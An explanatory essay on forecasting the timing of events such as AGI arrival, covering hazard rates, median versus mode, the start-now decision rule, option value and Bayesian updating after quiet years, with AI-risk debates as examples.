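# "It will happen eventually": how disagreement about timing drives arguments over AI and war

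## What does "it will happen eventually" leave out?

Warnings about war and technology often take the form of an eventual claim, a prediction with no date or period attached. "Nuclear deterrence will fail one day" is an eventual claim. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, states that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, "will eventually be built and might be built soon". People who accept the same eventual claim can still expect the event at very different times, and they then tend to disagree about whether anyone needs to act now. The terms for describing these disagreements come largely from actuaries and engineers, who have long had to estimate when people die and machines break.

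Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, agree that some event is bound to happen but disagree about its *hazard rate*, the probability that it happens in any given year if it has not happened before then. Ana thinks the hazard rate is 13%, and Ben thinks it is 1%.

The chance of getting through several years without the event is the product of the chances for each year. Ana's chance of getting through one year is 0.87, so her chance of getting through five is 0.87 to the fifth power, or about 0.50. She therefore thinks the event is as likely as not within five years. Ben's chance of getting through five years is 0.95, so he thinks the event has only a 5% chance of happening in that time.

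| Years from now | Ana: chance that the event has happened | Ben: chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 94% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap between them peaks at 76 percentage points after about twenty years and nearly disappears after several centuries. If Ana and Ben discussed only whether the event will happen, they would not discover that they disagree.

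A person's *timing distribution* is the full list of their probabilities, one for every possible date of the event and one for the event's never happening. Ana's list begins with 13% for the first year, 11.3% for the second (0.87 × 0.13) and 9.8% for the third. Adding the entries up to a given date gives the *cumulative probability*, which is what the table shows. A cumulative probability always covers some period, such as "within ten years", and that period is its *horizon*. (Martin Hellman, an engineer who writes about the risk of nuclear war, uses "time horizon" in a different sense.) If the hazard rates for successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the cumulative probability after t years is

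F(t) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

and when the hazard rate is the same every year this shortens to

F(t) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

The *median date* is the date at which F reaches one half. For Ana it is five years away and for Ben 69.

Both have so far given "never" a probability of zero. Suppose Ana comes to think there is a 10% chance that the event is impossible, and keeps her 13% a year for the other 90% of cases. Her five-year probability drops from 50% to 45%, and her median date moves back by less than a year. The larger change is in the long run, where her cumulative probability now levels off at 90%. Someone who gives "never" more than 50% has no median date.

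### Mode, median and mean

Forecasters often reduce a timing distribution to a single year, which may be its mode, median or mean. The *mode*, or most likely single year, is next year for both Ana and Ben, because the event can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then. Yet their medians are 64 years apart, and their means, the average waits, are about eight years for Ana and 100 years for Ben.

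Most real forecasts rise to a peak before they fall, but they too have a long tail to the right. A comment under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about a forecasting group's estimates, suggests this is because a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other. If the best guess is ten years, an error of that size gives five years or twenty. A log-normal distribution has this property because it is symmetrical in the logarithm of the wait. If its median is ten years and there is a two-in-three chance that the wait falls between five and twenty, its mode is about six years and its mean about thirteen. Three people with this same forecast could therefore appear to disagree if one quoted the mode, another the median and the third the mean.

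The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, discusses a published forecast of this shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave his probabilities for when AI will match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work. His distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks "4 years" is a poor summary of this forecast, because nearly everyone would hear it as "between 3 and 5 years", and many treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

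Confusing the mode with the median has already produced misleading news. The title year of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, was close to their mode. According to the AI Futures Project, when they released new estimates, the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but readers could not have learned the size of that change from the two figures the Post compared. They would have seen a delay even if his estimates had stayed the same.

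The mean has a worse defect. Koby Lewis (2026), in *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline?*, points out that it breaks down as soon as "never" has any probability. If the wait for an event that never comes counts as infinite, even a 1% chance of "never" makes the average infinite. If that wait has no value, the average is undefined. The conditional mean avoids this by averaging only over the cases where the event arrives, but it can hide a high probability of "never". A person who is 90% sure that AGI will never come, and otherwise expects it in two years on average, has a conditional mean of two years. Lewis guesses that most people who state a timeline have the median in mind, and recommends saying so and adding the probability of "never" if it is more than negligible.

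AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving at least two points on the distribution instead of the 50% year alone. The dates at which the cumulative probability passes 20% and 80% would be enough. For Ana these are roughly 2 and 12 years away, and for Ben 22 and 160. These dates show that Ben expects the event later than Ana does and is far less sure when it will happen, while their medians alone would show only that he expects it later.

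### Asteroids, old age and overdoses

Ana and Ben each assumed a hazard rate that stays the same for ever. That suits some eventual claims and badly misdescribes others.

An asteroid impact is close to the constant case. A large asteroid whose orbit astronomers haven't already worked out is about as likely to hit the Earth this year as in any other. Nothing builds up between impacts, so a thousand years without one don't make the next more likely.

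Death from old age has a rising hazard. In rich countries, a person's yearly chance of dying is about one in a thousand at thirty and roughly doubles every eight years, reaching about one in six by ninety. A thirty-year-old who assumed this hazard would stay constant would put the median date of their death almost seven centuries away. When a hazard is rising, someone can correctly judge this year's danger to be tiny but be wrong to assume it will stay that way.

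The claim that a drug becomes toxic at some dose is different again, because the threshold is measured in milligrams rather than time. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a patient's toxic dose is between 100 and 200 milligrams a day, and the patient now takes 50. If the doctor adds 50 milligrams every week, the patient reaches the toxic dose in one to three weeks. If the doctor adds 10 every month, it takes five to fifteen months, and if the doctor leaves the dose alone, it never happens. Ana and Ben could agree on everything about the drug and still disagree widely about the date, because they expect the doctor to raise the dose at different rates. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has used the amount of computation in an AI system's training as this kind of scale.

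A hazard rate can also fall, and then the inference from "there is always some risk" to "it will happen eventually" may be invalid. *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure*, a short mathematical post, considers someone who faces a risk of disaster again and again, for ever. If the risk stays the same, disaster is certain in the end, however small the risk. If the risk shrinks fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total, disaster is not certain; otherwise it is. For example, if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the total is 20% and the chance that disaster ever strikes is about 19%. If the risk instead falls to a half of its starting value in the second year, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, the total grows without limit and disaster is certain, although the chance of it in the first century is only about 41%.

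So showing that some risk will always remain is not enough to show that something will happen eventually. That also depends on how fast the risk is falling.

### Why "ever" and "never" fail differently

If Ben says only that the event will happen some day, a thousand years without it would not contradict him, and he would be right if it happened tomorrow. A single occurrence would refute someone who says it will never happen, but no amount of waiting could prove them right.

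Philosophers know this asymmetry from Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a single genuine counter-instance refutes a universal law, while no number of favourable observations can verify one. The reverse is true of a claim that something exists, which one example can verify but no number of failed searches can refute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. An eventual claim is hard to refute for the same reason, since an event that has not happened yet could still happen later.

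Computer scientists made the same distinction exact because they needed it to prove that programs work. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats the run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and every finite stretch of a run can be continued in a way that makes it happen. The "good thing" need not be desirable, so "there will eventually be a nuclear war" has the form of a liveness property. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) gives a practical example, in which a driver sits at a red light that does not change and cannot tell by waiting whether the light is slow or broken.

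The encyclopedia article *Safety and liveness properties* notes that putting a specific bound on when the good thing must happen turns the requirement into a safety property. "It will happen within ten years" is proved false if the tenth year ends without the event, whereas no length of waiting can disprove "it will happen." Most forecasters give a probability as well as a deadline, and a single outcome cannot disprove a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Ana gave five quiet years an even chance, so they would not prove her wrong, though they should move her view somewhat towards Ben's.

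### When something else can happen first

People sometimes argue that something will happen eventually because it is possible and there is plenty of time. A more defensible version of this argument is what the statistician David Hand (2014), in *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery*, calls the law of truly large numbers. Given enough opportunities, we should expect a specified event to happen, however unlikely it is at each one. For example, somebody wins the lottery because so many people play.

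A dispute over the less careful version broke out online in 2025. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, defended the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the discussion that followed, Raemon suggested to the AI researcher Nina Panickssery that her real objection was to the general argument that "things that can happen, eventually will". Panickssery agreed, saying the argument "proves way too much, including contradictory facts". For example, the laws of nature allow a child's first word to be "Mama" or "Papa", but it cannot be both, however much time passes.

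Raemon conceded the case of the single child and made a narrower argument, that something will probably happen if it is possible, some process is steering towards it and no other process is steering away from it. How long it takes depends on the process, and might be millions of years for evolution and far less for human engineers. By this reasoning, an observer of the first living cells could have predicted complex organisms, though not birds in particular.

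Panickssery accepted this for superintelligence itself, since people are trying to build it and nobody is effectively preventing them. She then used the same argument for a conclusion Raemon would not accept: a superintelligence that spares humanity is also possible, people are working towards it, and nobody is trying to bring about the opposite. I think Raemon's narrower argument holds on its own terms only if someone shows which process is stronger, which is the comparison of likelihoods Panickssery had asked for at the start.

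A calculation with rival outcomes supports her point. Hand's law applies only while the opportunities continue, and they stop once a rival outcome has ruled the event out. Suppose the event has a chance a of happening each year, a rival outcome has a chance b, and whichever comes first permanently rules out the other. One of them is certain to happen eventually, and the probability that it is the event is a/(a + b).

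If a rival outcome has a 3% chance each year, Ben, who puts the event at 1% a year, should now give it a 25% chance of ever happening, while Ana, who puts it at 13%, should give it 81%. Neither has changed their yearly estimate, but they no longer agree that the event is bound to happen, and this new disagreement comes entirely from their old one about timing.

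## When does the timing decide what should be done now?

Ana and Ben's disagreement about timing matters in practice only if it would lead them to act differently. Suppose they are considering a precaution with a *lead time* of five years, meaning that it takes five years to become effective. They can start now and have it ready by year 5, or start in ten years and have it ready by year 15. Starting now helps only if the event happens between years 5 and 15, because whichever they choose, the precaution will not be ready before year 5 and will be ready after year 15.

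The probability that the event happens between year 5 and year 15 is the cumulative probability at year 15 minus the cumulative probability at year 5. This is about 37% for Ana (87.6% − 50.2%) and about 9% for Ben (14.0% − 4.9%).

They then have to compare this with the extra cost of starting early, such as ten more years of salaries and maintenance. If that cost is 20% of the loss the precaution would avert, Ana should start now, because she puts the chance of averting the loss at 37%, and Ben should wait, because he puts it at 9%. If the cost is only 5%, both should start, and if it is 50%, both should wait. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the cost is between 9% and 37% of the loss.

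For a lead time of L years, a possible delay of D years and an extra cost c, measured as a share of the loss averted, the rule is to start now if

F(L + D) − F(L) > c

People who want a cheap precaution therefore don't have to convince everyone that the event is near. If the precaution costs 5%, Ana can get Ben's vote without changing his forecast.

### Slow precautions

People who expect the event sooner will be keener to start a given precaution only if it can take effect in time.

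| Lead time | Ana: chance that starting now, not in ten years, helps | Ben: chance that starting now, not in ten years, helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 9% |
| 5 years | 37% | 9% |
| 10 years | 19% | 9% |
| 20 years | 5% | 8% |

As the lead time grows, Ben's figure hardly changes, because he thinks one decade is about as dangerous as the next. Ana's falls sharply, because she expects the event to happen before a slow precaution is ready. Once the lead time exceeds about sixteen years, Ben has more reason to start than Ana does. If a precaution takes twenty years and costs 6%, Ben should start it and Ana should spend the money on something quicker.

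When the cost is 20%, Ben decides to wait. If the event hasn't happened in ten years and nothing else has changed, he will face the same 9% and the same 20%, and will wait again. With a constant hazard rate, waiting differs from never starting only if he expects something else to change. For example, the precaution may become cheaper, or he may learn more. He would also have a reason to wait if he expected the hazard rate to rise.

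### Values that look like dates

So far a loss in year 15 has counted as much as a loss in year 6, but many people give later losses less weight. If Ana and Ben keep the same probabilities but both discount future losses at 7% a year, and state the cost in today's money, her 37% falls to about 20% and his 9% to just under 5%. Ana is then close to indifferent about paying 20%, and Ben would no longer start at a cost of 5%.

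A discount rate can include beliefs about what will happen. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, notes that we may not be around to face later risks, and that unforeseen events may ruin long preparations. The rest of the rate can be purely ethical. Martin Rees (2021), in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, observes that people who agree there is a significant risk of climate catastrophe a century from now will still differ over how urgently to act. He attributes this partly to different expectations about growth and technology, but above all to the ethical question of whether to discriminate between people by their date of birth.

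At a discount rate of 1% a year, a loss a century away counts for 37% as much as the same loss today, while at 5% it counts for less than 1%. Two people using these rates could agree that a catastrophe will happen in a hundred years, and one would still give it almost fifty times as much weight as the other. Societies don't discount the future consistently. Rees points out that radioactive waste stores have to prevent leaks for at least 10,000 years, which implies a discount rate of about zero, though governments can't plan the rest of energy policy even thirty years ahead.

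Disagreement about the size of the loss can also look like disagreement about timing. If Ana's estimate of the loss is four times Ben's, a precaution that costs 20% of his estimate costs 5% of hers, so she would start it even if she accepted his dates.

Someone who says a danger is "a long way off" may be estimating when it will arrive or saying how much they care about what happens then. One way to find out is to ask what they would do if they accepted the other side's dates. If they would still wait, a forecast won't settle the argument, because their position doesn't depend on the dates.

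### What waiting can teach

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed when it is better to delay a decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates their idea with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, and clearing it is irreversible. If the owner waits, they may learn that the forest contains valuable genetic information and keep it, or learn that it doesn't and clear it then. Someone who compares only clearing the forest now with keeping it for ever leaves out this possibility, and will clear forests too readily. The *option value* of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, is the expected gain from being able to learn before committing.

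The same reasoning applies to precautions. Suppose Cara thinks Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right about the hazard rate, and a study due in a year will settle it. The five-year precaution would avert a loss of 100, and starting it at any time in the next ten years costs an extra 20. If Cara starts now, she gains 17.5 on average if Ana is right and loses 10.9 if Ben is right, so her expected gain is 3.3. If she waits for the study and starts only if it shows Ana is right, her expected gain is 6.8, even though the precaution will be ready a year later. Waiting is better because she avoids spending 20 for little benefit if Ben is right.

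If the study will take five years, waiting is worth only 1.2 and she should start at once. She should also start at once if she can get most of her money back. With a 90% refund if Ben turns out to be right, starting now is worth 7.7, which is more than waiting is worth even with the one-year study.

Option value is therefore a reason to wait only if people will learn something by waiting, and learn it soon enough. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, says that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker doesn't learn in the meantime. He and Michael Hanemann earlier pointed out, in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), that the original argument assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever anyone decided. Often it won't arrive that way. If people can learn how a precaution works only by starting to build it, the prospect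 of learning is a reason to start.

The prospect of learning more can also favour acting now. This happens when the permanent damage comes from failing to act, rather than from acting as in the forest example. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider a lake polluted by sewage. If the sewage keeps flowing, the trout may die out and another species may take their place, and the trout may then never return even if the water becomes clean. The authority knows that there is a point of no return but not when the lake will reach it. Controlling the pollution now keeps both choices open, because the authority can let the pollution resume if it later learns that the lake was safe. If it does nothing and learns that the lake was not safe, it can't bring back the trout.

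With many precautions against catastrophe, both acting and waiting have irreversible consequences. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where a government can't recover the money it spends if it acts or undo the warming that occurs if it waits. Knowing that a decision is irreversible therefore isn't enough to decide whether to act or wait until someone has compared the two consequences.

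Some people would rather wait for a warning than for a study. That works if the warning leaves enough time to complete the precaution, so two years' warning is too little for one that takes five. Suppose an unmistakable warning would come at least five years before the event in four cases out of five. Ana and Ben could then start when it came, and starting earlier would help only in the remaining fifth of cases. That cuts Ana's 37% to about 7% and Ben's 9% to about 2%. If the cost is 20%, both should now wait. If it is 5%, Ana should start and Ben should wait, so their disagreement now matters at a cost where it previously did not.

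### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument for waiting on AI comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He did not deny that evil AI might appear some day, but he said it might take hundreds or thousands of years and was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. He was more worried about jobs, and according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he later argued that hype about evil AI was distracting people from that problem.

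The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered him in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed. Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong Mars analogy. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

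Ng made one claim about dates and another about what anyone could usefully do. If his dates are right, the start-now rule supports him. With a constant hazard rate and a median date three centuries away, the chance that the event falls between years 5 and 15 is about 2%, so only a precaution that takes very few resources would be worth starting early. The asteroid example shows that an event fifty years away can call for action now if the lead time might be forty years, but not that an event three hundred years away does. However, Ng said he didn't know whether it would take hundreds of years or thousands, and someone that unsure should also give some probability to a much earlier date. His dates also now look untenable. *Broad timelines* reports that many people known for expecting human-level AI late now expect it in ten or twenty years, which is close to the lead time of a new field of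 research.

The asteroid is a weaker answer to Ng's other claim. Astronomers could calculate its orbit and engineers would know what they had to deflect, so there would be plenty to do. But in 2015 nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. Russell's colonists are a better reply, because people planning the voyage would know they needed air long before they designed the ship.

### Working on a danger before its shape is clear

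Toby Ord had already made a more careful version of Ng's complaint. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he asks when an hour of work does most to prevent human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He says we are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then find that another risk was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same person working later would know better what to work on. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

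Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Correcting a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training, because people have longer to use what they learn. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggested an early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered. He recommended spending the following decade mainly on strategy and growth, and leaving most of the research on particular risks until later.

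Ord soon added a note about a consideration he had missed. The sooner a danger arrives, the less work anyone will have done on it, so each extra hour spent preparing for an early arrival may achieve more. Cotton-Barratt built two models to see how much difference this makes. He compared work that would help if human-level AI came within twenty years with work that would help if it came in the fifty years after that. He assumed the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the effort, so each doubling of effort raises it by the same amount. An extra hour then achieves ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the work.

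He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he and Ord worked, to estimate the parameters. Their median estimate was that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. But they thought present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these three figures gives 3.3, so an hour of work aimed at the early case was worth about three times as much as one aimed at the later case, even though the early case was much less likely.

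The other model assumes that today's work attracts further work at a steady exponential rate. Work on the later case has extra decades to grow, so an hour spent on it comes out about one and a half times as valuable as an hour spent on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models. His inputs were guesses from five to eight people, and they varied widely. In the first model, the ratio is 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and 153 with all the highest. The models show that "it probably won't come soon" is not enough to justify ignoring the possibility that it will, but they can't be used to decide how to divide a budget.

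### Preparing for early and late arrival

In 2014 Ord relied on expert surveys whose medians for human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, about 25 to 35 years away. By 2026, in *Broad timelines*, his own median for transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation as a whole, was 2038, twelve years away. By his earlier reasoning, people should now be doing much more direct research. He accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours working on it directly. But he is so unsure of the date that he also recommends projects that will take many years.

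Ord's main advice is to plan for the whole range of credible dates. He compares a government minister who picks a convenient date from that range to a mayor who hears there is a 20% chance that the volcano next to the town will erupt next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. Both treat a possibility that the experts haven't ruled out as one they can safely assume. Ord also rejects waiting until the date is clear. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible because the others need more lead time than the warning gives.

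Ord therefore wants governments and universities to hedge by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be hedging so heavily against early arrival that some are in effect betting on it, and that they neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results.

He gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an impact, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for people to read it. He used to believe there was no longer time to write another. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

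To be worth choosing, a slow project that is worthless if the event comes first must therefore be at least 1/(1 − F) times as good as the best quick alternative, where F is the probability that the event happens before the project pays off. For a five-year project, this threshold is 1.25 on Ord's dates, about 2 on Ana's and 1.05 on Ben's. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many slow projects would pass this test even on Ana's dates. The test slightly favors slow projects, because it gives full value to a book that starts to have an effect only a month before the event.

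Long research projects may be worth starting even if advanced AI arrives before they are finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme can be useful if AI systems arrive that can continue it, because people would otherwise have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. A half-written book for the general public would not be useful in this way.

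One reader of Ord's essay agreed with much of it but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years, and thought work aimed at early arrival would achieve more because, if AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, today's companies and methods will still be around, and the danger will be greater. The reader also thought this work tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. The reader had most sympathy for the objection that much of the effort should go into improving the future that follows if humanity keeps control, and that such efforts achieve more if AI comes late, but was very uncertain and did not accept either claim.

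The difference in probabilities explains only part of this disagreement. The reader's milestone may well come before Ord's, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even if the figures are taken at face value, a 50% chance within five years only halves the value of a five-year project, which may still be someone's best option. The reader's conclusion depends much more on the claim that work achieves more if the milestone comes early.

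*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined that claim two months before Ord's essay appeared. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future will be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a handful of people will be less likely to seize power. Leaving aside how likely each case is, someone trying to prevent an AI takeover would therefore need to reduce the risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 case than in the 2035 case for focusing on 2027 to be worthwhile.

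According to the paper, experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, but donors probably do not, because large sums are hard to spend well in a short time. For people who want to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, the paper tentatively recommends focusing on the later dates. So two people with identical forecasts could reasonably choose different work because they have different skills or care about different outcomes.

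The 30–50% figure deserves little weight. One author's estimate of the value of the future in the 2027 case is almost five times the other's, and they say that repeating the exercise another day could easily have reversed the ranking. The reader's point about work remaining useful is stronger. Forethought agrees that research aimed at early arrival builds a community that can later turn to other problems, but adds that people can't always postpone long-range work without loss.

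The reply is therefore persuasive for a researcher who already has the skills, and much less so for a donor or a student who is years from being able to contribute. It also conflicts with Ord's advice less than it seems to, because he is mainly concerned with the mix of projects across the whole community. Most people could work on early arrival while a substantial minority worked on projects that take five years or more. By December 2026, the end of 2027 was about a year away, so it was too late to prepare for the earliest of Forethought's three cases by starting a PhD or a book.

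## What should a year without the event do to the forecast?

Suppose Dan is 99% sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days, with each day equally likely, and gives the other 1% to its never happening. After 990 days, it hasn't happened. Dan could conclude that the event must be imminent, because only ten days are left for it, or that he was wrong and it isn't coming, and he would be partly right either way.

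Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, Dan should weight each possibility by how likely it made 990 empty days. If the event was never going to happen, 990 empty days were certain. If it was going to happen, there was only a 1% chance that it would fall in the last ten days. Multiplying by Dan's initial probabilities gives 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for "never" and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for "still to come". These are almost equal, so his confidence that the event will happen at all should have fallen to about 50%. But that 50% is now spread over only ten days, so the chance for the next day has risen from 0.1% to about 5%.

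| Days without the event | Chance that it will still happen | Chance that it happens the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
| 999 | 9% | 9% |

Dan hardly needs to change his mind for most of the period. His confidence falls by one percentage point over the first 500 days and by 91 points over the last hundred.

In general, let p be the initial probability that the event ever happens, and let G(t) be the cumulative probability at time t on the assumption that it does. If nothing has happened by time t, the probability that the event is still to come is

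p(1 − G(t)) / [p(1 − G(t)) + (1 − p)]

The chance that the event happens in the next day or year is the current probability that it will ever happen, multiplied by the hazard rate it would have if it were certain to happen eventually.

### The desk and the bus

People find this hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and leaves them somewhere else 20% of the time. The desk has eight drawers, all equally likely, and the student opens them one by one. If L₀ is the initial chance that the letter is in the desk and n is the number of drawers, then after i empty drawers the chance that it is in the desk (L) and the chance that it is in the next drawer (S) are

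Lᵢ = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

Sᵢ = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both are 33%. The researchers use the term "hope function" for how either probability changes during the search.

The bus problem has the same structure. A tourist arrives at a stop at 11:30 p.m., knowing that 60% of routes still run this late and that a running bus is equally likely to come at any time in the next half hour. If no bus has come by 11:55, the tourist should estimate a 20% chance that one still will.

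The 61 subjects, undergraduates and high-school seniors, each answered two problems. Some versions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change. Thirty-five subjects saw that the overall chance falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next drawer or the next five minutes rises, but only 12 saw both. Nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers.

About two-thirds of the answers came from holding one figure constant, and they were split about equally between two mistakes. Some students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, which makes it 80% likely to be in the last one. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points for every empty one, so after seven drawers they put the chance at 10% when it should have been 33%. Someone who made the first mistake about a long-awaited event would stay as sure as ever that it was coming,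 and someone who made the second would give up on it too soon.

One student who answered 80% throughout wrote: "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think students like this one treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. All of them had taken some statistics, where they had learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one. Finding a drawer empty, however, does give the searcher information about where the letter is.

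The researchers then changed the story so that students could see the missing 20%. The desk now has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is certainly in one of the ten. A third of the students in one survey solved this version. In a second survey, 44% worked out the chance that the letter was in an unlocked drawer, and 67% worked out the chance that it was in the next drawer. Yet none of the 163 people in the two surveys went on to solve the bus problem, perhaps because a bus timetable has nothing that obviously corresponds to the locked drawers.

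The trick works for Dan too. Each of his days holds about 0.1% and "never" holds 1%, so "never" is worth about ten locked drawers. After 990 days without the event, he has ten drawers left to open and ten locked ones. The event then has a 50% chance of ever happening and a one in twenty chance of happening the next day.

### Waiting without a deadline

The chance for the next day rises in Dan's case because his 1,000 days are running out. Falk and colleagues also consider a drunk man at his front door who may have the wrong bunch of keys and can't remember which ones he has tried. Each failure makes it more likely that he has the wrong bunch but doesn't narrow down the keys, so the chance that the next key works falls, and so does the chance that any key in the bunch works.

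A quiet year should also lower the forecast for an event with a constant hazard rate if the event may never happen. If Ana again gives "never" 10%, then after about sixteen quiet years she should put the chance that the event ever happens at about 50%, and her chance for the next year should have dropped from 11.7% to 6.5%. If Ben also gives "never" 10%, he needs about 219 quiet years to reach 50%.

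A long wait doesn't by itself make an event overdue. In *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, Sornette and Knopoff show that the effect of a quiet year depends on how quickly very long waits become unlikely. If they become unlikely faster than a constant hazard rate would imply, each quiet year shortens the expected remaining wait. If they do so more slowly, each quiet year lengthens it. *Time-Decreasing Hazard and Increasing Time until the Next Earthquake* gives an example of a lengthening wait from worldwide records. Just after an earthquake of the type it studies, the expected wait for another is about 2 months. After two months without one, the expected remaining wait is 2.2 months, and after a quiet year it is 2.4 months.

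Under a log-normal forecast, such as the one with a median of ten years and a likely range of five to twenty, the median remaining wait first shrinks and then grows as years pass without the event. After ten such years, it has fallen from ten years to about six. After forty, it is about nine.

Each year without the event moves the median *date* later, whatever happens to the remaining wait, because it rules out an early date. If Ana is certain of her 13%, her median date will always be five years away. This is correct for a constant hazard rate, although people often mock forecasts that do it.

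A year without the event can never make a median date earlier, so a forecaster who moves to an earlier date must have learned something else. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved to later dates for AGI during 2025, then to earlier ones in the first months of 2026. A year without AGI could account for some of the first change but not the second, which FutureSearch attributes to rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic.

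### How many quiet years separate Ana from Ben?

Cara thought Ana and Ben equally likely to be right about the hazard rate. Suppose the study she was waiting for never appears, so her only evidence is whether the event happens each year. Ben gave each year a 99% chance of passing without the event, and Ana gave it 87%. Each year without the event therefore multiplies the odds in Ben's favour by 0.99/0.87, or about 1.14. After five such years, Cara should think Ben 66% likely to be right.

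To shift the odds between two hazard rates by a factor of K takes

t = ln K / ln[(1 − h_low)/(1 − h_high)]

quiet years. For a tenfold shift from Ana to Ben this is about 18. If the event did happen in some year, that alone would shift the odds thirteen to one towards Ana, as much as twenty quiet years shift them towards Ben.

Cara's forecast for the next year starts at 7%, the average of the two rates. It falls to 5% after five quiet years and 2% after eighteen, even though she considers only constant rates. Sornette and Knopoff likewise point out that when earthquakes strike at random, the time since the last one is irrelevant only to someone who already knows the average rate.

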